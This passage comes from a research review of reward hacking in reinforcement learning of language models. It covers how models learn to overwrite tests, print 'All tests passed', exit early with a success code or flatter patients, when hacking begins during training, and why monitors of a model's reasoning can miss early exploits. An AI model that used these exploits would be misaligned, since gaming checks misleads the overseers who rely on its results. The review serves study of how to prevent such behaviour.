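The researchers then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept only solutions that passed the test, a common practice among developers that also keeps every successful cheat. Of the 15,599 remaining solutions, fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were hacks. After fine-tuning on this data, the models still hacked at a rate near zero, but during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached peak hack rates of 80% to 90%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hack rate stayed near zero, so the hacks in the data were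 the cause.

Not every model was susceptible. Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after the contaminated fine-tuning, and the rates for two smaller models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. The fine-tuning data also affected which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini did in some of its cheats. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead.

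Khalifa and colleagues next varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 solutions. In all three models, hacking began later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. For Llama3.2-3B, all three runs eventually reached a hack rate near 80%, so less contamination only delayed the outcome. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 5% run levelled off at about 19%, while the others reached 45% to 52%. The 19% rate could be a different endpoint or a long plateau.

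The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data can matter more than their number. Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on fewer than 200 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 100 hacks among 2,000.

A model can learn an exploit from text that condemns it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, continued pretraining four models on about 47,000 synthetic documents. The documents described three ways to fool pytest, a common tool for testing Python code, and called them misaligned. One way is to end the program with a success code before any test can fail. After ordinary instruction tuning and 500 steps of GRPO on hard programming problems, all four models hacked. Llama-3.1-8B was among them, so its resistance to hacking in Countdown-Code was not a fixed property of the model.

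Without the documents, the two models that the researchers tested rarely passed even the flawed tests after reinforcement learning. The problems were too hard to solve honestly, and the models did not find the exploits in 500 steps of training, though using them would have earned full reward. When a prompt described the exploits instead, all four models again learned to use them. Hu and colleagues found that adding a prohibition to this prompt delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

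### Exploits that take more work

An exploit can be hard to carry out even when every prompt contains what the model needs. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. The simplest version stated the answer directly, while the others required one, two or three steps of calculation to find it, so that 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3.

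With the direct answer, the model earned almost the full reward within a few training steps. Each additional step of calculation slowed learning, but all four versions ended with a reward close to 1.0. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model will hack when the exploit is easier to discover than the solution. Even three steps of simple arithmetic are probably much easier than the problems, so the experiment does not show what happens when the exploit is about as hard as the task.

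The research group EleutherAI tried exploits with a wider range of difficulty and had trouble getting models to hack. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits only require a particular string in a comment, while others are hard for the best open models. Every problem contains a hint from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the algorithm settings, the mixture of exploits and the number of attempts. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts to solve the problem that happened to pass weak tests.

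Ability does not seem to explain the whole difference. EleutherAI fine-tuned two other models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 different kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. A model that can find an exploit may therefore try it so rarely that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reinforce. The group's budget limited these runs, so hacking might still have emerged later.

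### Predicting the onset

Deng and colleagues studied onset on a much larger scale, with 325 runs of up to several hundred steps. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts are hacks. Most runs used the LeetCode environment in which a model can overwrite the tests. The others used a version that asks for minimal code and shows the model example tests, which it can pass by hard-coding their outputs.

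The hack rate before training did not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach 50%, and some that rarely hacked got there quickly. This is consistent with the results on exposure, which compare patterns within one run and so under the same training conditions. Across runs, the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of rollouts per prompt also changed the onset. It also matters which behaviours are counted as hacks at the start. In the environment with visible examples, hard-coding took over even though obvious cases of it were rare at first and faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common.

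More rollouts per prompt led to an earlier onset, as the sampling formula suggests. An exploit with a probability of 0.16% has a 2.5% chance of appearing among 16 rollouts and a 9.7% chance among 64. However, a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many rollouts as a step with 16, so onset at an earlier step does not necessarily mean that it took fewer rollouts in total.

The common practice of putting easy prompts first also made reward hacking begin earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard prompts late in training, and that correct solutions to those prompts are too rare to compete much with exploits.

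SimHack is a simulator that predicts when hacking will begin in a training run without carrying out the run. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, scores them relative to their group as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities for every prompt. It learns from real runs how much a hack on one prompt affects the others. SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used to make predictions for eight training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model.

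SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When the researchers instead used five real runs of each set-up to predict the median of five others, the prediction was off by 23.5%. SimHack did better because the onset varies so much between random seeds that even five real runs give a poor estimate. Both errors were exactly zero for one set-up with a lower learning rate, probably because no run reached 50% and Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset in such cases. Without this set-up, SimHack's average error would be 12.9%.

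The researchers then designed new prompt orders, picked four that SimHack rated as promising, and tested them in real runs. On average, hacking began after almost twice as many steps (96.6% more) as with four simpler orders. Before hacking began, the models also solved slightly more problems correctly. A developer who stops training before that point would benefit from both effects. But the new orders only delay hacking, since the prompts and the loophole are the same, and the result gives no reason to think that training would eventually end without it.

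### Signs before hacking becomes visible

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) examined whether what a model can say about exploits could warn a developer to stop training before the model uses them often. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model using incomplete tests with three known loopholes. At regular intervals during training, they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers.

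The model's ability to judge correctness passed a fixed threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the tests at step 47, and its ability to explain exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at step 164. Honest training could also improve the model's ability to judge correctness, so that ability is not a very specific warning. A combined score that requires all three abilities at once passed its threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the results, though they report that the score also passed nearby thresholds before hacking began.

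The combined score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate alone could predict. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with a low score had a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, compared with 37% for those with a high score.

Beigi and colleagues also replaced the flawed tests with complete ones while training a hacking model. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score barely changed. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They link the faster return to the model's lasting knowledge of the exploits. The remaining 3% hack rate may also explain part of it, because a policy that still hacks occasionally does not have to search for the exploit again.

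EleutherAI tried to estimate hack rates that are too low to measure directly. It used importance sampling, starting the model's reasoning with a passage that makes an exploit more likely. To correct for how unlikely the model would have been to write that passage itself, each resulting exploit counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1, where p(y) is the model's probability of producing the passage y and q(y) is the probability that the passage's actual source produces it.

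Early in training, these estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. Their trend was more useful: it perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later became common from those that did not. But this was an easy test with only 16 cases, most of which compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other data. The project also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning, so the model did not have to find the exploits itself.

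The estimates were too low because they were based on deliberate exploits, and most early ones seem to have been accidental. EleutherAI found 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, and in 62.5% of them the model's reasoning contained no mention of exploiting, cheating or bypassing anything. Later in training, the share fell to 16.7% of 192 exploits. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change in their model, which described 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions at step 40 but only 14% at step 200, when it usually described the output as wrong. A monitor that searches the model's reasoning for an intention to cheat could therefore miss the first exploits that training reinforces.

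## Why an exploit grows once it is found

Training reinforces exploits that earn reward as well as correct solutions, so an exploit that earns the same reward as a correct solution takes over only if it grows faster. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some think reinforcement learning only selects among responses the base model already gives, while others think it makes exploits more common relative to correct solutions.

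### Common responses get larger updates

A response affects the update in proportion to how often the policy samples it. For a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive

d/dt log(h/c) = h · A_h − c · A_c

where h and c are the probabilities of an exploit and a correct response, and A_h and A_c are their rewards minus the current average reward. If the two rewards are equal, this is the equation of the three-outcome model, and the more common response gains on the other.

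An exploit with a higher reward than correct responses can still become less common relative to them at first. Suppose that correct responses have a reward of 1 and make up 20% of rollouts, exploits have a reward of 3 and make up 2%, and failures have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.26, so share times advantage is about 0.148 for correct responses (c · A_c) and only about 0.055 for exploits (h · A_h). But once failures have almost disappeared, the average reward is above 1. Correct responses then have a negative advantage, and the exploit replaces them.

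Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, find the same effect among correct solutions trained with GRPO. Their policy started with equal probabilities and concentrated on whichever correct response happened to appear more often in the early samples. GRPO gives an accepted exploit and a correct solution the same advantage, so chance could also decide which of them the policy learns if they start out about equally common. This may be one reason runs with identical settings end differently.

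### The growth condition

These equations give each response its own parameter. In a neural network, making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Moya and colleagues account for this in the condition they derive for the hacked share to grow.

They divide responses into correct ones, exploits and rejected failures. For each group, there is a direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. If these directions are s_c, s_h and s_f, V is the share of responses the grader accepts, and q is the hacked share, then

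d/dt log(h/c) = V(1 − V) · [ (s_h − s_c) · (s_c − s_f) + q · ‖s_h − s_c‖² ]

The hacked share grows whenever the bracket is positive. Exploits make up a share q of the accepted responses, so they contribute the same share of the push toward those responses. Moya and colleagues call q · ‖s_h − s_c‖² the hack bias. It is never negative, and it increases with the hacked share if the directions stay the same.

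The other part of the bracket is the correctness-to-hack leakage, which is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over failures also favour exploits over correct responses. For example, suppose that correct programs often include a test function, exploits always do, and failures rarely do. Learning to write correct programs would then make test functions more common, which would help exploits more than correct programs. Leakage can also be negative. If correct solutions need long reasoning and exploits skip it, learning to reason for longer works against the exploits.

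In the three-outcome model, the leakage is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if q, the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits, is more than half. With shared features, the threshold can be lower. In a bandit experiment by Moya and colleagues, the hacked share started at 30% and grew.

The true reward can rise even as the hacked share grows. If acceptance rises from 40% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 25% to 50%, correct responses still increase from 30% to 40% of the total. If acceptance then rises to 95% and the hacked share to 70%, correct responses fall to 28.5%. Correctness also rose and then fell in the bandit that started with a hacked share of 30%. It fell throughout when the hacked share started at 50%, and rose along with the proxy reward when the hacked share started at 10%.

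The condition describes only the current policy. Each update changes all three directions as well as the hacked share, so leakage that helps the exploit at one step may hinder it a hundred steps later. Growth can also stall once the grader accepts nearly everything, as in the three-outcome model.

### The argument that training only filters

The theoretical case for inheritance comes from the KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible policy under this penalty. For a single prompt, the objective is

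Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

and the probabilities must sum to 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for this constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

The best policy is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing this formula for an exploit h by the same formula for a correct response c cancels Z:

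π*(h) / π*(c) = π_ref(h) / π_ref(c) · exp((r(h) − r(c))/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the odds are the same as in the reference policy. Training then removes rejected responses but leaves the mixture of accepted ones unchanged, as multiplicative updates do in the three-outcome model.

Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 10% of the time and an exploit 2% of the time. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives a correct answer about 42% of the time and an exploit about 8% of the time. With β = 0.1, these figures are about 83% and 17%. Exploits become more frequent in both cases, but they still make up one sixth of the rewarded answers.

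This result holds for each prompt separately, and the total over many prompts can be misleading. Suppose a policy solves an easy problem 80% of the time and never exploits it, while on a hard problem it gives correct answers 5% of the time and exploits 5% of the time. If both problems are sampled equally, 5 of every 90 accepted responses are exploits, or 5.6%. After filtering until the grader accepts every response, the easy problem has only correct answers and the hard problem is still split evenly, so the overall share of exploits rises to 25%, even though filtering hasn't favoured the exploit over correct answers on either problem. On a problem that the policy never solves, filtering would make even a very rare exploit almost the only response.

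Training usually takes many small gradient steps, often with a weak KL penalty or none, so it may not reach this optimum. Whether training behaves like a filter in practice is an empirical question.

### The leaky-test comparison

Zhang's comparison of original and more extensive programming tests is the most careful evidence for inheritance. Zhang trained five seeds with each set of tests, without a KL penalty, and preregistered the main analysis, which set the threshold for harm at a loss of 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on held-out tasks. The upper confidence bound on the observed loss was 0.75 points.

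The share of accepted programs that failed the larger test set did not increase significantly between the first quarter of training (14.5%) and the last (15.2%), even though these programs were rewarded. In about 12% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger tests, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that were probably wrong.

To check whether training had created these errors, Zhang sampled programs from three untrained models. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs as among the trained models'. Checking the original tests before training also predicted which tasks would have false positives. On tasks this check flagged as leaky, 45.9% of accepted programs failed the larger tests during training, compared with 2.1% on the others.

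The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against growth, because Zhang did not preregister the comparison with untrained models. A preregistered follow-up trained two other small models for 800 steps, twice as long, and again found no growth. But for one of these models, the follow-up had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

### The argument that training amplifies

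In other experiments, researchers report exploits that were absent or very rare before training. Wu and Tang chose models released before reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks became standard, so that earlier training of this kind could not explain any hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these models ended with a hack rate of 99.9% and solved only 1.2% of problems. In Countdown-Code, hack rates in some models also rose from near zero to as high as 90% during reinforcement learning.

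*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that the exploit rate rose from 0.0% to 49.8% in an environment where models can define their own test function. Filtering for accepted responses could have produced much of this increase, because the untrained model solved only about 40% of problems, and an exploit might have been the only accepted response on many of the others. Training still improved accuracy. The exploit could also have had a nonzero probability before training, even though its measured rate was 0.0%.

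*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same problem. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning and concludes that training creates new failures. In some settings, exploits were especially common among responses whose proxy reward had improved. A filter would also produce this pattern on tasks where correct answers were rare.

A fall in correctness is better evidence of amplification. A filter multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, which is at least 1 because rejected responses lose probability. If the grader accepts every correct response and gives exploits no higher reward, filtering cannot make correct responses less common on any prompt.

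In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, reinforcement learning did more than filter out rejected responses. They trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. A filter would have left many more correct responses, since they were as common as exploits in the fine-tuning data.

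### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Training can therefore do more than filter, but it did not noticeably do so in Zhang's experiment. Li, Pandey and Chen propose that the difference depends on how many prompts the same exploit works on. Exploiting an error in one task's tests usually works only on that task, while overwriting the tests works on every task.

The experiment that tested this is small enough that every probability can be calculated exactly. The prompts are the 64 multiplication problems with two factors from 2 to 9, and the possible responses are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. Supervised training first taught it to solve some problems most of the time and others almost never, and to give certain wrong answers occasionally. After this training, its accuracy was 44%.

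For each prompt, the grader accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer, so its false positive rate is always 1 in 99. The number of prompts that share the same accepted wrong answer varies from one, where every prompt has its own, to all 64. None of these wrong answers is the correct answer to any prompt.

The hacked share, averaged over prompts, started at about 0.128. After 400 steps, it had fallen to 0.025 when each prompt accepted a different wrong answer, but had risen to 0.160 when all 64 prompts accepted the same one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. A separate experiment varied the number of prompts sharing an error and the false positive rate, each by a factor of eight. The number of prompts sharing an error explained 43% of the variation in the log-odds of exploits to correct answers, while the false positive rate explained 12%.

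Li, Pandey and Chen then gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same weights. The number of prompts that accepted the same wrong answer no longer made a clear difference. Even when all 64 prompts accepted it, the hacked share fell by 0.09 and accuracy reached 95.9%. The original result must therefore depend on prompts sharing parameters.

### How other prompts push an exploit up or down

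Suppose that the exploit is the answer "97", which is not the product of any of the pairs. The grader accepts it on a share u of prompts, and accepts a share V of the policy's responses on every prompt. Shared parameters then affect the exploit as follows:

1. On a prompt where the grader accepts 97, this answer earns 1 and the average reward is V. Its advantage is 1 − V, so the update makes it more likely.
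2. On a prompt where the grader rejects 97, it earns 0. Its advantage is −V, so the update makes it less likely.
3. All these updates change the same weights. If the network produces 97 in a similar way on every prompt, making it more or less likely on one prompt does the same on the others.
4. If 97 is equally likely on all prompts and they affect one another equally, the total push is proportional to

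u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training pushes an exploit up when u, the share of prompts on which it works, is greater than V, the share of responses the grader accepts. In this experiment, V was about 0.475 before reinforcement learning, so u − V is about −0.46 for an exploit that works on one prompt in 64 and about +0.53 for one that works on every prompt. Training would push up an exploit that works on three quarters of prompts at first, then push it down once V passed 0.75.

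When each prompt has its own parameters, the prompts where 97 is rejected have no effect on those where it is accepted. The exploit then competes only with the correct answer to the same prompt.

Training on other prompts does little to reinforce a correct answer in this task, because 42 is right for 6 × 7 but wrong for almost every other prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen measured this by comparing the directions of updates on different prompts. Updates that favoured each prompt's accepted wrong answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 when all prompts shared that answer, compared with 0.03 for updates that favoured correct answers.

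The simple formula needs a correction because a rejecting prompt pushes an exploit down only to the extent that the policy produces it there. Supervised training had taught each wrong answer mainly on the prompts that would later accept it. When a quarter of the prompts accepted an answer, they already held 68% of its total probability, so the downward push was weaker than u alone suggests. A control experiment started from models that gave the same wrong answer about equally often on all prompts, and changed only which prompts accepted it. Shared parameters now suppressed the exploit more than separate ones did whenever any prompt rejected it.

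The corrected formula still omits influences that were typically about as large as the ones it includes. It correctly predicted the direction of the push from other prompts for 93% of averages over prompts, but for only 70% of individual prompts.

### Learning rates and seeds

The formula describes very small steps, and larger steps can reverse the result. The table shows how much the hacked share changed with Adam, a common optimizer, at four learning rates.

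| Learning rate | Each prompt accepts a different wrong answer | All prompts accept the same one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The hacked share always ends higher when all prompts accept the same wrong answer, but the learning rate determines whether it rises or falls from its starting level. A large step can carry the policy past the region where the calculated direction applies. Adam also divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so a rare response may get nearly as large an update as a common one, which would weaken the usual advantage of common responses. With separate parameters, exploits also rose above their starting level under Adam at high learning rates, but never under plain gradient descent.

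The main result uses a learning rate of 0.001, because Li, Pandey and Chen chose the smallest rate that earned nearly the highest proxy reward. At this rate, the average rise in the hacked share depends on the single seed that ended at 0.56. This is good evidence that training does not suppress a widely accepted exploit as it does narrow ones, but weak evidence that the exploit grows. The evidence for growth is much stronger at 0.003, where the hacked share rose in all ten seeds. With sampled GRPO, the share rose by an average of 0.663 when all prompts accepted the same wrong answer and fell by 0.103 when each accepted a different one.

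The difference also matters for repairing a grader. In another experiment, the grader accepted two wrong answers on each prompt, one that was the same for every prompt and one that was different for each. Removing the shared answer eliminates 64 errors, as does removing all the separate ones. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the separate ones. At 0.003, the gap was 38 points. The proxy reward was above 97% in every case, so it would not have revealed the problem.

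### How far this explains the disagreement

The proposal fits several of the language-model results. Overwriting the tests works on every problem in the LeetCode environment, and copying the hint works on every prompt in Moya and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, there are no prompts on which the grader rejects the exploit and so makes it less likely. Zhang's false positives, which were specific to each task, did not spread.

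These results only partly match Zhang's. Narrow exploits almost disappeared in the multiplication task, while the share of wrongly accepted programs in Zhang's runs stayed flat. A wrong program for one task may have so little in common with responses to other tasks that those responses hardly affect it. Li, Pandey and Chen present their account as a hypothesis and suggest testing it on Zhang's published rollouts.

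An exploit can work on every prompt and still not take over. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the grader accepted each trigger phrase on all problems, yet the rarer phrase, which had a negative conditional advantage, became less frequent. Six of the eight models trained directly on Countdown-Code did not learn to hack, although they could have rewritten the test on every problem.

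Some evidence suggests that exploits spread between prompts in larger models. Deng and colleagues used SimHack, which models this spread, to identify prompts that contribute disproportionately to hacking. In real training runs, acting on its predictions delayed the onset of hacking. These results do not show whether prompts that reject an exploit suppress it elsewhere, which is the more surprising part of the proposal.

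The multiplication task probably also exaggerates the advantage of a widely accepted exploit, because its correct answers have almost nothing in common across prompts. A language model that learns to check its arithmetic or handle edge cases in code can use that skill on many problems, so training on other prompts would reinforce honest solving as well as the exploit.

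## How honest solving competes with the exploit

One force in GRPO pulls the policy back toward honest solving, although the argument that training ends in hacking also assumes there is none. GRPO scores each rollout against the average reward of its group. Honest solutions raise that average, so an exploit gets a smaller advantage the more often the policy solves the problem honestly.

### What a higher solve rate changes

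Suppose that nearly all the rollouts in a large group are honest attempts, which earn 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. One rollout is an exploit that always earns 1. If honest attempts succeed with probability s, the group's mean is about s and its standard deviation is about √(s(1 − s)). The exploit's advantage is therefore

(1 − s) / √(s(1 − s)) = √((1 − s)/s)

The table shows this calculation for three solve rates. The middle rate is realistic for the LeetCode environment. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports an average solve rate there of about 35% when hacking begins.

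| Honest solve rate | Exploit's average lead in reward | Exploit's advantage | Exploit share needed to outnumber correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | +3.00 | 9.1% |
| 35% | 0.65 | +1.36 | 25.9% |
| 80% | 0.20 | +0.50 | 44.4% |

At a solve rate of 80%, the exploit gets one sixth of the advantage it gets at 10%. But at any solve rate below 100%, it still earns more than an honest attempt does on average. Rad and colleagues compare training under GRPO to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, in which a type becomes more common if its fitness is above the population average. An exploit that always passes has above-average fitness until every rollout passes.

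Whether the exploit must eventually displace honest solving depends on whether the policy can learn from its failures to make its honest attempts succeed more often. If it cannot, training can only change how often it exploits and how often it tries honestly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of choice by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies and letting training change only their weights. Under the exact gradient, the weight of every policy with less than the highest average reward goes to zero. An honest policy that succeeds 80% of the time would therefore still disappear, though later than one that succeeds 10% of the time.

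Their experiment shows this kind of selection in a real model, though without an exploit. They fine-tuned a small model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". On one set of questions, Alice tries to answer and Bob refuses. After reinforcement learning on these questions, the model almost always answered as Alice, although it still got 37% of them wrong. Training had selected the Alice behaviour as a whole, including its wrong answers, based on its average reward.

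If the policy can learn which solutions work, correct solutions compete directly with the exploit and earn the same reward. In the three-outcome model, the more common of the two then wins. Exploits outnumber correct solutions once they make up more than s/(1 + s) of rollouts, where s is the solve rate. This tipping point, shown in the last column of the table, is 9.1% for a solve rate of 10% and 44.4% for a solve rate of 80%. A language model is probably somewhere between a policy that can learn which solutions work and one that can't, since it learns from some failures and repeats others.

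### Why an honest run can stay honest

The exploit always earns more reward on average than honest solving, so a high solve rate cannot protect a run by itself. It may do so if the policy finds the exploit late. By then, correct solutions may be far more common than the exploit, and honest attempts may succeed so often that the exploit would add little reward.

GRPO's updates also fade as honest solving improves. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the learning signal is strongest when half of a group succeeds. Suppose a group has one successful exploit and 15 honest attempts, each of which has a 99% chance of success. All 16 rollouts then pass 86% of the time, and the exploit gets no advantage. If one honest attempt fails, the exploit's advantage is only +0.26, compared with +3.87 if all 15 fail. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns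 that loss and accuracy curves can look stable when updates stop having an effect.

Both kinds of protection work only if correct solutions earn as much reward as the exploit. In Prime Intellect's keyword experiments, including the hidden word raised the reward of even a perfect text, so easy tasks made hacking begin earlier.

A model can still learn an exploit that earns less than a correct solution if correct solutions are rare. Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat environment in which each patient's question suggests a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions are wrong. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches a physician's answer, and 0.5 if it doesn't match but agrees with the patient. The model learned to agree with wrong suggestions, which Wong and colleagues call a suboptimal strategy.

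Always agreeing with the patient is suboptimal only for a model that can often find the right answer. This policy would earn 1 when the patient was right and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.75 on average. Before training, the model answered only about 25% of these questions correctly. Unlike in the LeetCode environment, honest solving could become the better strategy here without being perfect, but it would have to succeed more than 75% of the time.

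### A retreat from hacking and a return to it

Models tend to hack more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three games, and most hacked more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Helff and colleagues found that models took shortcuts mainly on the medium and hard versions of their train puzzles. However, both results describe models that had already been trained, and harder tasks may encourage hacking for reasons other than a low solve rate. Wu and Tang studied the competition during training and directly changed the supply of honest reward.

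In the runs described earlier, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tried to rewrite the tests, went back to honest solving and then returned to hacking, with all five seeds. Each run lasted 200 steps of 256 rollouts. The first rewrites contained real checks, which the model's own code failed. At step 5, for example, Phi-4-mini wrote a check with the wrong expected answer and earned only the 0.5 for code that compiles. From about step 25, the models instead printed a message such as "All tests passed", which earned the full 3.5 regardless of what the solution did.

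The retreat between steps 10 and 25 shows that training can move a policy away from an attempted exploit. The first rewrites rarely earned reward, so honest attempts were the better choice even though few of them succeeded. The print statements passed every time, so training no longer favored honest attempts.

Honest solving competed weakly with the exploit in both models. When Wu and Tang trained them without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the test problems and Llama solved 6.8%. After training with access, their hack rates on the test set were 99.9% and 78.9%. When Wu and Tang then removed access, the models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, so they had also become worse at the task.

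Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice during the retreat taught the models what kind of output passes, which helped them find the better exploit. The experiment doesn't test this. The print statements might instead have been present but rare from the start, and taken 25 steps to spread.

### Limiting how many correct solutions count

To test whether models return to hacking because honest solutions rarely earn reward, Wu and Tang first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and did not return to hacking during the run. Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, did return to hacking.

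This comparison has the same weakness as the results on finished models, because changing the problems changes more than the solve rate. Easier problems may, for example, need shorter programs or have tests that a model is less likely to rewrite. Wu and Tang therefore also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, trying limits of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of the 256 rollouts in a step. With tighter caps, the honest phase was shorter and successful hacking began sooner in both models, including Phi-4-mini, which had stayed honest on the easier problems without a cap.

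Capping the number of correct solutions kept for training increases the exploit's share of the update. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts has eight correct solutions, one exploit and seven failures. Each of the nine passing rollouts gets an advantage of +0.88, so the exploit receives one ninth of the total positive advantage. If the algorithm then keeps only two of the correct solutions, without recomputing the advantages, the exploit's share rises to one third. The policy learns less from its correct solutions, although it produces them just as often.

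Wu and Tang changed only the cap and left the rest of the training set-up alone, so their result is stronger evidence than a correlation between difficulty and hacking. The problems, the loophole and the starting model were the same at every cap and therefore cannot explain why hacking began sooner. The steady trend over five caps also makes a chance result less likely, although Wu and Tang do not report repeated runs at each cap.

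Removing correct rollouts also makes the update smaller and leaves its positive and negative advantages unbalanced, which might destabilize training by itself and explain the result. Removing the same number of rollouts at random would be a useful control. The runs lasted only 200 steps, too few to tell whether Phi-4-mini would have stayed honest indefinitely without a cap.

### Training on easier problems for longer

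Wong and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment for 400 steps, using three sets of 992 problems and ten runs per set with different seeds. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They counted a run without a monitor to detect exploits as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct solutions.

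Models hacked in all ten of these runs on the hard set and in six of ten on the easy set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Even among runs with hacking, models trained on the easy set later solved about 4 percentage points more of a common set of test problems with the loophole closed.

The six easy runs that hacked show that no particular solve rate is safe. They started with a solve rate of 49%, well above the 35% at which hacking typically began elsewhere in the study.

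The researchers then continued all the easy runs to 800 steps to check whether the other four were merely slow to hack. The hack rate and test performance of each run barely changed. The extra 400 steps were more than five times the average delay, so the honest runs should have begun to hack if easy problems had only postponed hacking by about the average. The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that the supply of honest reward can change where training ends. Wu and Tang's cap changed this supply more cleanly, but they did not extend their runs to see whether the difference lasted.

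Training on the easy set also seems to have two possible endpoints. Among runs that differed only in their seeds, some ended in hacking and others in honest solving. Easier problems appear to make honest solving more likely without ruling out hacking.

### How much the 800-step result can show

Ten seeds per set leave considerable uncertainty. If difficulty had no effect and exactly four of the 20 runs stayed honest, all four would belong to the same set about 9% of the time. Wu and Tang's results make the difference more convincing, and Wong and colleagues found the same trend in runs with monitors. But they tested only one model and extended only the runs on easy problems.

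A more specific concern is the learning rate, which fell gradually on a cosine schedule in the original runs. If the schedule reaches zero at step 400, the learning rate is down to about 4% of its peak by step 350. A run that continued with such small updates would barely change, whether or not it had reached an endpoint. Wong and colleagues do not report the learning rate for the extension.

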